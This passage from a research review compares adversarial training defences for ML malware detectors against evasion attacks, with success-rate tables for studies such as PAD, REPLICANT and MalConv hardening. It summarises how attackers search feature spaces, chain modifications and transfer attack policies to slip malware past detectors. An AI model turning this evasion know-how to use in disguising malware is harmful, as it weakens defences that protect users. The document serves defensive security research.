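The table slightly understates how well joint training worked, because the 9% and 7% come from detectors trained on ten-round attacks, whereas the joint detector trained on five-round ones. Five-round training on Disp alone gave 13%, so the joint detector did almost as well against Disp even though only a third of its modified samples were made with that attack. Against Kreuk it did better than the specialised detector. Lucas and colleagues explain that a detector needs relatively few Kreuk samples to learn to resist that attack, and that the Disp samples also help.

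At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the joint detector caught 91.2% of unmodified malware and the original caught 96.1%, so the joint detector would miss about 49 more programs in every 1,000. Kreuk samples probably account for much of this loss, since training on Kreuk alone lowered detection by a similar amount and training on IPR or Disp alone did not. Detection was still recovering when training stopped. It had risen from 83.8% after 10,000 batches to 89.1% after 25,000.

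All of these tests applied one attack at a time. No test file contained both displaced code and optimised bytes at the end, so we can't use the success rates of 14%, 13% and 21% to estimate how often an attacker who uses both would succeed. Even an attacker who tries the three attacks separately on each program, and needs only one to work, could succeed on between 21% and 48% of programs, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same ones. Combining the modifications in one file could raise the success rate further.

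IPR and Disp attacks succeeded least often against specialised detectors, so Lucas and colleagues suggest that combining several such detectors might work better. This could help against the union, provided that the right detector's verdict overrides the others. It is less clear whether it would help against a composition, because every detector would face a file containing a modification it was not trained on.

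### A test on unfamiliar changes to the file's structure

Lucas and colleagues tested the joint detector against one more attack, adapted from a tool called MAB-Malware. Its changes include renaming the sections of a Windows file, adding data to them, adding new sections, and invalidating the checksum in the file's header. On the same 100 malicious programs, the joint detector had a robust accuracy of 49%, compared with 23% for the original.

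This is a real gain against changes that the training attacks were not designed to imitate, although about half of the tool's attacks still succeeded. Five of the tool's seven modifications occasionally broke the program, so robust accuracy against working malware may be higher than measured for both detectors. Some of the changes were also more familiar than others, because the version of Kreuk used in training also puts its bytes in a new section at the end of the file.

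Lucas and colleagues ran this test only on the joint and original detectors. A detector trained on Disp or Kreuk alone might have done as well, so the result doesn't show that the benefit came from training on several attacks. They also don't report how many of the changes a typical test file received. Even if some files received several, none were also modified with IPR, Disp or Kreuk, so the test is better evidence about new modifications than about new combinations of old ones.

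### Mixing attacks on Android features

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, came closer to the worst case over a union of attacks. They represented each Android app with 10,000 Drebin features and assumed that an attacker could add most of these features and hide some of them. They trained a network on a mixture of attacks, adapting an idea from work on image classifiers that face several kinds of perturbation.

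The mixture consists of four versions of PGD, which differ in how they distribute their changes:

- The ℓ1 version changes one feature at a time.
- The ℓ2 version changes features in proportion to their influence on the loss.
- The ℓ∞ version moves all the features it can by the same small amount at each step.
- The Adam version uses a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each feature separately.

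For every malicious app, the training procedure runs all four attacks to the end, converts their results back to zeros and ones, and keeps only the result with the largest loss. Li and Li call this the "max" strategy.

They also tested a stronger version that chains the attacks. It runs all four, keeps the best result, and starts all four again from it, for up to five rounds. The final feature vector can therefore contain changes from several attacks.

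Besides a single network, Li and Li trained two deep ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks in a weighted sum. They trained the plain ensemble as a whole on the max attack. In the diversified ensemble, they also trained each member on a different attack, except one, which they trained on unmodified apps. The table shows the share of 800 malicious apps that each detector still caught. The "hardest single attack" is whichever of the four PGD versions reduced detection the most overall.

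| Detector and data | Hardest single attack | Best of four for each app | Chained attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single network, Drebin | 72.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Plain ensemble, Drebin | 81.8% | 71.0% | 38.3% |
| Diversified ensemble, Drebin | 84.5% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Single network, Androzoo | 52.4% | 42.3% | 29.8% |
| Plain ensemble, Androzoo | 88.4% | 83.9% | 59.6% |
| Diversified ensemble, Androzoo | 88.1% | 82.8% | 72.8% |

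Training on the mixture helped a lot. Without hardening, detection under the best of the four attacks was 0% on Drebin and 22.6% on Androzoo, a collection of more recent apps. But chaining the attacks lowered detection in every case, by 6 to 33 percentage points compared with choosing the best of the four. A detector that caught 88% of apps under each attack separately could catch only 60% when the attacks were chained.

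The chained attack used only modifications that were allowed in training. All four versions of PGD are allowed to change the same features, in any combination, so the combined modifications were already inside the perturbation set in feature space. The detectors failed on them because the attacks used in training had not generated them.

In Li and Li's experiments, both ensembles resisted the chained attack better than the single network on Androzoo but worse on Drebin. Li and Li also show mathematically that an ensemble can make smaller errors than its best member, but that its errors have no upper limit when the members are weak.

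Li and Li's detectors may be weaker than their detection rates suggest, because the study did not reset the thresholds to a common false positive rate. On Drebin, false alarms rose from 0.3% of benign apps without hardening to between 3.7% and 5.0% with mixture training, so the hardened detectors caught some of the extra malware by flagging more apps overall, including benign ones. The attacks may also be less dangerous than they appear, because the modified apps often didn't work. Li and Li converted feature changes into real apps and checked ten of them. Two could not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran after modification, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed.

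### Four obfuscations in one app

The same study contains a more direct test of combined modifications, although Li and Li give it little attention. They applied four techniques that hide or clutter an app's code (Java reflection, string encryption, variable renaming and junk code), first separately and then all together on the same app. None of the detectors had trained on these techniques as such, and the obfuscation tool did not use the detectors' scores.

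On Drebin, combining the techniques made hardly any difference, and the single network trained on the mixture still caught 98.2% of the malware. On Androzoo, the same kind of network caught 86.7% of apps with junk code, the hardest of the four techniques for it, but only 48.3% of apps with all four. This drop is what one would expect if the techniques' effects on the score add up. But the two ensembles caught 100% and 96.6% of the apps with all four, so a detector can resist the combination without being trained on it.

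These figures come from few apps. The Androzoo percentages match a sample of only 29 apps for the combination and 105 for junk code, presumably because the tool could not process the rest. With 29 apps, a measured rate of 48.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 66%. Even 66% is well below 86.7%, but the two groups contain different apps, and the 29 may have been harder to recognise even before they were modified. The attacker in this test also did not search for the combination that would fool the detector most.

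### PAD and its guarantee

The later paper *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), which has the same lead author as *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, describes a defence meant to withstand the chained attack. It adds a second model, the adversary detector, so that an attacker has to get past both models. The adversary detector gives a high score to apps whose features look unlike those of ordinary apps. If the malware detector classes an app as benign but the adversary detector's score is above its threshold, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis.

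During training, the attack therefore looks for the modified app x′ that maximises

$$F(x')-\lambda\,\psi(x')$$

where F is the malware detector's loss, ψ is the adversary detector's score, and λ sets how much that score counts. A good attack makes F large while keeping ψ small.

Unlike the max strategy, the mixture built by Li, Cui and colleagues can switch between attack methods during the search, without waiting for each to finish. At every step, it computes one move each for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of PGD, rounds the three results to valid feature values, and keeps the one with the highest value of the formula. The next step starts from that result.

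The second model also serves a mathematical purpose. The loss of a neural network usually has many local peaks, and an attack can get stuck on a low one. Subtracting a suitable ψ can turn this landscape into a single hill, so that an attack that keeps climbing approaches the true maximum. Li, Cui and colleagues prove that this happens under several assumptions:

- The malware detector is smooth, meaning that the slope of its loss never changes faster than some limit L.
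- The adversary detector is strongly convex, meaning that its score curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount M.
- The weight λ is large enough that λM exceeds L.
- Every feature stays within a fixed range, which together form a "box" of permitted feature vectors.

The last assumption affects which combinations of modifications the guarantee covers. Features can change in any combination inside the box, so the attack used in training could in principle find the result of applying two program modifications together, as long as each modification and the combined result stay inside the box. The guarantee does not cover a modification that changes a feature the defender assumed was fixed, whether the attacker uses it alone or with others.

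Even inside the box, the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It concerns how well the training procedure finds and learns from bad cases, and it doesn't certify that the finished detector will classify any particular app correctly. The bound on the search is also very loose. After T steps with d features, the share of the possible increase that the attack may still have missed is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{T}{d}\,c\right)$$

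where c depends on the two models and cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, this comes to at least 0.99. The theorem would thus hold even if the attack had achieved only 1% of the increase available to it.

The theorem's assumptions also probably do not hold exactly. Li, Cui and colleagues chose a network design for the adversary detector that is meant to ensure ordinary convexity, but the theorem requires strong convexity. They examined the curvature of the combined objective for 100 apps from each of two datasets. On Malscan, a set of about 23,000 apps, the objective still curved upwards in some directions, which a concave (single-hill) objective cannot do. They report that PAD was still robust on Malscan, so the evidence for its robustness comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

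### What PAD's 27 attacks have in common

Li, Cui and colleagues report that PAD kept its accuracy above 83% on Malscan under 27 attacks, but most of these attacks are closely related to those used in training. Seventeen are versions or mixtures of the same three PGD methods. Eight more use gradients to choose which features to add. The remaining two are mild forms of mimicry that make an app's features resemble those of a single benign app.

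The experiment included 31 attacks on Malscan. The four left out of the count are mimicry attacks that try imitating 10 or 30 benign apps, and they lowered accuracy to between 54% and 69%. PAD is therefore robust mainly to attacks that follow gradients through the feature space it was trained on.

Within that space, it solved much of the problem that Li and Li had found. The next table compares PAD's accuracy on modified malware with that of a network trained by their max strategy. In both cases, the attacker knows the whole system, including any adversary detector.

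| Detector and data | Best of three PGD attacks for each app | Chained attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max-strategy training, Drebin | 80.6% | 69.6% |
| PAD, Drebin | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Max-strategy training, Malscan | 61.8% | 47.1% |
| PAD, Malscan | 85.3% | 83.5% |

Chaining the attacks lowered PAD's accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with 11 and 15 points for the other network. The malware detectors in the two systems wrongly flagged similar shares of benign apps on Malscan (8.6% and 8.8%), so false alarms do not explain the difference. PAD does have the advantage that it can abstain. Li, Cui and colleagues set the threshold for this so that the adversary detector flagged 5% of the apps in a validation set. Somebody would have to examine the flagged apps that the malware detector had classed as benign.

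The false alarms are a serious problem. The false alarm rate on Malscan was already 2.7% before hardening, far above the 0.1% that Lucas and colleagues allowed. PAD's results therefore can't show whether a detector could withstand chained attacks under a limit that strict.

### Mixed attacks that combine nothing

A more recent study uses the language of combination but again trains on a union. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, published in 2025, work with the network traffic that malware produces instead of the program files. They treat training as a game. The attacker assigns weights to several basic attacks, the defender assigns weights to several basic detectors, and each side keeps adjusting its weights in response to the other. The attacker in this game seeks to maximise

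$$\sum_i w_i\,L\big(a_i(x),y\big)$$

where each aᵢ is one attack applied to the original sample x, wᵢ is its weight, and L is the detector's loss.

On one dataset, an earlier ensemble called Omni detected over 80% of the modified traffic when the attacker used equal weights, but only 22% when the attacker could adapt them. The new detector, NashAE, still detected around 80%. But the formula never applies one attack to the output of another. If the weights add up to one, the sum is a weighted average of the attacks' losses, so it can't exceed the loss from the most effective single attack. This attacker is therefore no stronger than one who picks the best attack for each sample, which is what the max strategy already assumes.

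To test composition directly, researchers would train a detector on two families of modification separately, as Lucas and colleagues did, and then attack it with files that contain both, choosing the second modification based on the first. They would keep the total change to each file within the limit for a single attack, so that any extra success came from the combination and not from a larger change. None of these studies ran that test on working programs. Of the ways an attack can differ from those used in training, combining familiar modifications is the least tested in these studies, although the attacker needs only techniques that the defender already knows.

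## What happens when the attacker searches differently or gains new modifications?

The chained attack got past Li and Li's detectors by searching the permitted changes more thoroughly than the training attacks had. Any search method that reaches versions of the malware the training attack never produced can give an attacker a similar advantage. An attacker can also keep the old search method and add new modifications. A defender can prepare for a better search by improving the one used in training, but cannot train on code that nobody has collected yet.

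### Five searches over the same set of changes

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili et al., 2018) compared several search methods and found that the choice of method made a difference. It represented each Windows program as 22,761 ones and zeros, with one digit for each Windows function called by programs in the collection. The attacker could turn zeros into ones but not ones into zeros.

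Five attacks searched this set of permitted additions:

- dFGSM moves all the features in small steps towards a larger error, then rounds each to 0 or 1 at a fixed cut-off.
- rFGSM takes the same steps but draws the cut-off at random for each feature.
- BGA switches on, at every step, all the features with a large enough influence on the error.
- BCA switches on only the single most influential feature at every step.
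- An older method by Grosse and colleagues tries to raise the network's "benign" output, not its overall error.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one neural network on unmodified programs and five more, each on samples from one attack. They then ran every attack against every network. The table shows the share of 3,800 malicious test programs that each network classed as benign.

| Trained on | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
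|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No modified samples | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Every hardened network resisted the attack it had trained on, and most failed badly against at least one other. BCA training was the most extreme case, lowering BCA's own success rate to almost nothing but leaving the other four attacks at over 90%. BCA can add at most 50 features in its 50 steps, while dFGSM and rFGSM can add thousands, so the network had trained on only a small part of the permitted set. BCA was also the weakest attack on the unhardened network, which fits the pattern Lucas and colleagues later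 found with IPR.

A difference in reach can't explain every failure, though. dFGSM and rFGSM follow the same gradient with the same step size and differ only in how they round at the end, yet the network trained on dFGSM let through 21.1% of the rFGSM samples. It also let through 99.2% of the samples from Grosse and colleagues' method. The network trained on rFGSM let through 35% of the samples from that method and at most 7% from each of the other attacks.

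Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that random rounding helped by producing more varied samples. To check this, they estimated how many distinct malicious feature vectors each network was trained on per original program. The ratio was 4.0 for rFGSM, 3.5 for BGA, 2.6 for dFGSM, 1.6 for Grosse and colleagues' method and 1.0 for BCA. The network with the highest ratio had the best result against its most damaging attack, and the network with the lowest ratio had the worst. The other three did not follow this order. No attack succeeded more than 69.3% of the time against the network trained on Grosse and colleagues' method, but one succeeded 99.2% of the time against the dFGSM network, which had a higher ratio. With only five hardened networks, the pattern is no more than suggestive.

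Some of the protection also came from raising more alarms. The unhardened network flagged 8.2% of benign programs and the rFGSM network flagged 11.8%. Both rates are far too high for an antivirus product. Al-Dujaili and colleagues didn't adjust the thresholds to equalize the false alarm rates. They also changed only the numbers representing each program, without building the modified programs, so the experiment compares search methods and doesn't estimate the risk from real malware.

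### When someone searches the old changes harder

Training with rFGSM did well against the attacks available in 2018. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) applied it to Android apps and tested it against a newer search, σ-binary, which looks for the fewest feature changes that make malware pass as benign. They also tested PAD and a network trained with Li and Li's max strategy. The attacker knows each system completely, including PAD's adversary detector.

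| Detector | ℓ2 version of PGD | σ-binary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on rFGSM | 89.2% | 99.5% |
| Trained with the max strategy | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| PAD | 79.9% | 94.6% |

These are attack success rates on the Malscan apps, with no limit on the number of changes. When PAD's developers tested it on the same dataset, gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time. The middle column is more surprising, because PAD trains on a mixture that includes the ℓ2 version of PGD. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that earlier studies ran such attacks for too few steps and used the same settings against every detector. If they are right, running a familiar attack more carefully, without any new method, removed most of PAD's apparent robustness.

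Rounding affected the attack's success here too. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi took an attack designed for images, which produces fractional feature values, and changed only the rule for converting those values to zeros and ones. Its success rate against PAD rose from 8.3% with the best existing rule to 36.8% with theirs. Against the rFGSM-trained detector, it rose from 26.1% to 68.4%. Testing with only the older rules would have made both detectors look much safer than they were.

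Hardening did force the attacker to change more features. With fewer than ten feature changes, σ-binary evaded several defences that rely on a second model without adversarial training more than 90% of the time. With so few changes, it evaded PAD only 36.3% of the time, though this rose to 89.8% when it was allowed 50. How much this matters depends on how difficult it is for a malware author to add 50 features, which Jafari and Shameli-Sendi couldn't determine because they worked entirely in feature space.

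### Two attacks that build working apps

Bostani and colleagues compared two attacks that produce working apps. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, whereas EvadeDroid uses only the detector's outputs. The researchers hardened a neural network with each of these attacks and with JSMA, which works in feature space. Their data came from about 150,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious.

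The next table shows the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training, in percentage points. Bostani and colleagues subtract any resistance that comes only from the limit on how many features the attacker may change. A zero therefore means that training added nothing, though the network may still have caught some of the modified malware.

| Trained on | Drebin, PK-Greedy attack | Drebin, EvadeDroid attack | RAMDA, PK-Greedy attack | RAMDA, EvadeDroid attack |
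|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 31.0 |
| EvadeDroid | 0.0 | 17.7 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| JSMA | 59.3 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 61.0 |

With the 10,000 Drebin features, training the network on one realistic attack did not protect it against the other. Training on PK-Greedy samples worked very well against PK-Greedy but was useless against EvadeDroid, and training on EvadeDroid samples gave little protection even against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA samples was a much better choice for a defender who didn't know which attack to expect, although those samples don't correspond to any real app. With AIMED on Windows, by contrast, training on feature-space samples gave almost no protection against real modified programs.

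With RAMDA's 379 features, EvadeDroid goes from the worst source of training samples, as it was on Drebin, to the best, with gains of about 85 points against both attacks. PK-Greedy training now gives some protection against EvadeDroid, though only half as much as against PK-Greedy. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a random search can cover a small feature space more evenly than one that follows the model's gradients. The two realistic attacks ran under different limits on RAMDA (90 feature changes for PK-Greedy training, 50 for EvadeDroid), but this probably matters little, because JSMA training gave gains only three to four points higher at the lower limit than at the higher one.

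The small feature space is not enough by itself either. Bostani and colleagues hardened a linear model and a decision tree on RAMDA features. With EvadeDroid training, the linear model gained only 31.7 points against PK-Greedy and 23.3 against EvadeDroid itself. JSMA and PGD training gave it larger gains but notably reduced its accuracy on unmodified apps. With JSMA training at a limit of 30 changes, the decision tree gained 48.9 points against PK-Greedy and 40.5 against EvadeDroid, but at a limit of 75 the gains were 11.3 and 0.7. The researchers fixed the random seed instead of repeating each run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

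PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid differ in both their search strategies and the modifications they use, so either or both differences could explain the 0.3 on Drebin. Separating the two effects requires a test in which both attackers use the same gadgets.

### The same gadgets in different hands

McFadden and colleagues ran such a test with two attackers, their own REPLICANT and APG, which is similar to PK-Greedy. Both could read the detector's confidence score. APG ranks the gadgets by how much each contributes to a benign verdict and adds them in that order. REPLICANT learns a policy, a rule that picks the next gadget based on the current state of the modified app. While learning, it chooses partly at random, so it tries many sequences that a greedy search would never consider.

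McFadden and colleagues hardened seven kinds of detector with each attack. In each of 15 rounds, they added the new evasive samples to the detector's training data and retrained it. All the detectors use Drebin features, even the one called RAMDA, which is also the name of the smaller feature scheme. The table shows attack success rates after the last round, averaged over ten random seeds and two training periods.

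| Detector | APG-trained, APG attack | APG-trained, REPLICANT attack | REPLICANT-trained, APG attack | REPLICANT-trained, REPLICANT attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM (linear) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| SecSVM (linear, with capped weights) | 49.3% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 13.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 19.6% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
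| HCC (network that groups similar apps) | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| DRMD (trained by trial and error) | 12.2% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Mean | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

On average, the detectors trained on REPLICANT resisted both attackers, and the ones trained on APG resisted neither very well. The random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, is the clearest example of a detector that resisted only one search. After APG training, APG evaded it 7.8% of the time and REPLICANT 77.4%, though both had the same gadgets. A defender who tested this detector with APG alone would have thought it safe. RAMDA and DRMD behaved similarly.

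The averages also include detectors for which the choice of search made little difference. APG training did not protect the plain linear SVM, which APG still evaded every time. Because the training failed even against the attack it used, REPLICANT's 99.9% evasion rate against the same model is no evidence about transfer. The model's linear form can't be the only reason for the failure, because REPLICANT training reduced both attacks' evasion rates to about 10%. Without the SVM, the average evasion rates after APG training are about 25% for APG and 56% for REPLICANT, so the gap between the two searches remains.

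HCC is an exception in the other direction. After REPLICANT training, APG succeeded against it 51.2% of the time, slightly more often than after APG's own training. APG's simpler greedy search was the more dangerous one for this detector. HCC raises the average in the table to 16.3%, from about 10.5% for the other six detectors, so the average understates the risk to a defender who uses HCC.

Bostani and colleagues' results left open whether the new search or the new modifications mattered more, and comparing DeepDrebin across the two studies helps answer this. Both studies based the network on the same earlier design and gave it Drebin features. In Bostani and colleagues' experiment, training on the greedy attack gave the network no protection against an attacker with a different search and different modifications. In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, training on the greedy attack held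 a new search with the same gadgets to 12.1%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different data and training procedures, but it suggests that the unfamiliar modifications weakened the defense more than the unfamiliar search did in Bostani and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the learned attack made better training data

McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of its samples. APG is deterministic and reuses a small group of gadgets, whereas REPLICANT contributes every distinct evasive version it finds while learning, including crude ones from before its policy has settled. This agrees with what Al-Dujaili and colleagues found for random rounding.

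However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the samples' variety from the effect of their number. In one set of runs, REPLICANT collected over 16,000 distinct samples in its first round alone, while APG has no learning phase and collects samples only as it attacks each app. McFadden and colleagues don't report a comparison using equal numbers of samples from both attacks, so part of the benefit may come from having more samples.

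A side experiment by McFadden and colleagues shows how easily a defender could stop too early. When REPLICANT had the same learning time in every round, the number of new evasive samples fell from 15,776 in the first round to 134 in the tenth and 82 in the last, as if the detector had few weaknesses left. They then repeated the process but doubled the learning time every five rounds. In the eleventh round, just after a doubling, the attack found 3,444 new samples, compared with 88 under the fixed schedule. The detector in the second run had already trained on more attacks, but an attacker with more time to learn could still find weaknesses in it.

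The extra robustness came at a price on unmodified apps. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which falls when a detector misses malware and also when it raises false alarms. In the first month after training, the average score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after APG training and 74.8 after REPLICANT training. The loss was very uneven:

| Detector | No hardening | APG-trained | REPLICANT-trained |
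|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM | 81.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 68.3 | 60.8 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 71.3 | 65.9 |

SVM, SecSVM and DRMD accounted for nearly all of the F1 loss from REPLICANT training. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and ended with the lowest attack success rates of all seven detectors, so a detector can resist both searches well without losing much F1. SecSVM lost almost 18 points, which would be hard to accept in a product however robust it was. An F1 score doesn't distinguish between missing malware and flagging benign apps, and flagging more benign apps would also make attacks look less successful.

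### New gadgets of a familiar kind

In these tests, the defender had trained with every gadget the attacker could use. McFadden and colleagues then hardened the detectors with only half of the gadgets. The attacker started with the same half and received another 10% of the full set at each of five further tests, until all the gadgets were available. For the Drebin features, the defender trained on roughly 1,570 gadgets, and the attacker gained about 314 more at each step.

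When the attacker was limited to the same half of the modifications used in training, the results resembled the earlier ones. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on REPLICANT and 49.5% of the time against those trained on APG. When it could use the full set, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. For comparison, a version of REPLICANT that could see only the detector's verdicts evaded unhardened detectors with Drebin features 98.8% of the time. The conditions differ somewhat, but the hardened detectors had plainly lost most of their protection.

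The attack was of the same kind as before, and the new gadgets differed from the old ones only in the features they added. So a detector can become robust to the transplanted code in a test and remain vulnerable to transplanted code in general. A defender who knows only that a detector trained on "gadget transplantation", as the attack is usually described, knows little about whether it will withstand new gadgets.

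This result is worse than that for code displacement, where training on small changes also protected fairly well against larger ones. A new gadget may contain a feature that never appeared in any modified training sample.

Simple counting makes the size of the problem clearer. If an attacker combines k gadgets from a full set of n, and the defender trained on half of them, the share of combinations that contain only familiar gadgets is

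$$\frac{\binom{n/2}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\approx\frac{1}{2^{k}}$$

When the list of gadgets doubles, half of the individual gadgets are familiar to the defender, but only about 3% of five-gadget combinations consist entirely of familiar ones. The defender has therefore trained on a small part of what the attacker can build. But a single new gadget might also be enough to change the verdict, if it adds a feature that the detector strongly associates with benign software. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

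The experiment may overstate the danger. The split was artificial, and real attackers may gain gadgets more slowly. A defender can also collect gadgets from new benign apps, so the two lists might never differ as much as they did in the last step. In addition, all the held-back gadgets affected features that the detector already reads. Future apps will sometimes use functions that didn't exist when the defender chose those features, and a gadget that adds only such functions won't affect the detector's output until someone updates the feature list. But McFadden and colleagues tested only one family of modifications, and a real attacker can add others.

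At every step as the gadgets changed, detectors trained on REPLICANT resisted it better than those trained on APG, but the difference shrank from about 41 percentage points to five. Training on REPLICANT also reduced F1 more, and by the end of the test it gave little extra resistance in return.

APG, the weaker attacker, initially had a success rate of 14.6% against the detectors trained on REPLICANT and 26.6% against those trained on APG. McFadden and colleagues found that as APG's set of gadgets grew, the two groups became about equally robust to it. They conclude that defenders have to repeat adversarial training as attackers gain new modifications. They did not test how much retraining would bring the success rate back down, which a defender would need to know to judge whether keeping up is practical.

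## Does robustness survive an attacker who adapts to the hardened detector?

A malware author whose old trick stops working will probably look for one that still works. Some tests of hardened detectors don't allow for this, and tests that only replay old files can make a detector look much safer than it is.

### Replaying stored samples

When an attacker modifies a file until a detector misses it, the modified file exploits that detector's particular weaknesses. Another detector may have different weaknesses and catch the file, even if that detector hasn't been hardened.

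In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman and colleagues measured this with three ordinary Windows detectors. The first was MalConv, and the second was a random forest that reads summary features such as byte frequencies and text strings. The third uses ssdeep, which fingerprints a file piece by piece so that it can still recognise the file after parts of it have changed. The researchers modified malware with Disp or IPR to evade one detector at a time, then tested all three on the modified files. The table shows the share of malware each detector caught before and after modification.

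| Files modified to evade | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MalConv | 80.1% → 38.2% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 100% → 97.1% |
| Random forest | 84.3% → 84.3% | 60.1% → 46.3% | 100% → 95.8% |
| ssdeep | 80.7% → 81.0% | 84.8% → 74.8% | 100% → 16.5% |

The rows start from different figures because the attack tool could process different programs for each target. When the target was the random forest, it could process only about a third of the malware. ssdeep starts at 100% because its database held the fingerprints of the unmodified test files. MalConv's entry in the second row looks doubtful because its counts are exactly the same before and after the attack, although the attack changed the bytes that MalConv reads. Even without that entry, modifications that badly damaged the targeted detector's performance lowered the other detectors' detection rates by at most ten percentage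 points.

None of these three detectors had trained on modified malware. A hardened detector may therefore catch stored samples partly because it is a different model from the one the attacker used. The comparison with hardening is loose, because these detectors read files in different ways, whereas a defender usually retrains the same kind of model on the same kind of input. Old samples may evade a retrained model more often, unless it has trained on them.

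Phantomware fine-tunes MalConv on synthetic representations of malware. Rullo tested the resulting detector on 1,961 modified files that other attacks had optimised against the original MalConv, and it caught 1,886 of them (96%). Rullo takes this as evidence of protection against adaptive threats, but the attacks never had access to the fine-tuned model, so the test doesn't show how well that model would detect files optimised against it.

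### Transferring the attack's policy

An attacker can also transfer a method of attack instead of finished files, and McFadden and colleagues compared the two. Both start with the attacker training REPLICANT against a surrogate, a detector that the attacker owns. In sample transfer, the attacker modifies malware until the surrogate misses it, then submits the app to the target. In policy transfer, the attacker uses the trained policy directly on the target and may submit up to twenty versions of each app. The target returns only "malicious" or "benign". If the result is "malicious", the policy adds more gadgets and the attacker submits the app again.

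The surrogate and the target always had different training data, and they could also differ in other ways. These are the attack success rates:

| Further difference between surrogate and target | Sample transfer | Policy transfer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Training period | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Type of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Feature scheme | 42.5% | 78.8% |
| All three | 41.3% | 73.0% |
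| Average over all 1,764 pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% |

Testing these targets only with stored samples would overstate their robustness. They stopped more than half of those samples, but an attacker with the same gadgets and the same surrogate could evade them almost four times in five. DRMD, the detector trained by trial and error, looked especially safe against stored samples. When the surrogate differed from it in all three ways, stored samples evaded it 4.2% of the time, but the policy did so 41.1% of the time.

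Much of the advantage comes from being able to submit more than once. Policy transfer overtook sample transfer within three submissions on average. An attacker who picked gadgets at random, also with up to twenty submissions, succeeded 59.4% of the time, so random changes with feedback from the target did better than optimised files without it. Learning which gadgets to add and when to submit raised the success rate by about another 19 percentage points.

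The experiment shows that a replay test misses most of what an attacker gains from interacting with the target. But these targets were not adversarially trained either, so it can't show how much such a test overstates a hardened detector's robustness.

### How far malware studies adapt their attacks

Tramèr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, which is a much higher standard than just interacting with the target detector. Few malware studies come close. The table groups some of the main malware studies by what the attacker did.

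| What the attacker did | Study and hardened detector | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Submitted stored samples | Rullo, fine-tuned MalConv | 4% |
| Reran known attacks | Lucas and colleagues, MalConv trained on three attacks | 13–21% |
| Reran known attacks | McFadden and colleagues, mean of seven REPLICANT-trained detectors | 10–16% |
| Reran known attacks, adjusted for a second model | PAD's developers, PAD | under 17% |
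| Used a new search | Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, PAD | 94.6% |

The middle group is the largest and includes the work of Al-Dujaili and colleagues and of Bostani and colleagues. Bostani and colleagues reran PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid on each hardened model, with the same limit on feature changes as in training. Most of the success rates in the table are not comparable, because they come from different data and different limits. The two for PAD come from the same collection of apps, but the attacker in the second had no limit on the number of changes.

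"Reran known attacks" can mean anything from a quick check with default settings to a serious attempt, as the more careful run of PGD against PAD showed. Even σ-binary, the new search in the last row, is a general method for detectors whose inputs are ones and zeros. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi didn't design it specifically for PAD, so it falls short of what Tramèr and colleagues did.

Pierazzi and colleagues provide an earlier example of a new attack defeating a hardened detector, although the hardening was not adversarial training. Sec-SVM limits the weight that a linear detector can give to any one feature, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The researchers transplanted gadgets into 4,108 malicious apps that Sec-SVM had detected, and every app that their tool processed without an error evaded the detector. The attack had to add more features than it needed against the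 ordinary detector, but this took little extra effort because a single gadget adds many features. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting the features an attacker must change, as Sec-SVM's developers did, overstates robustness.

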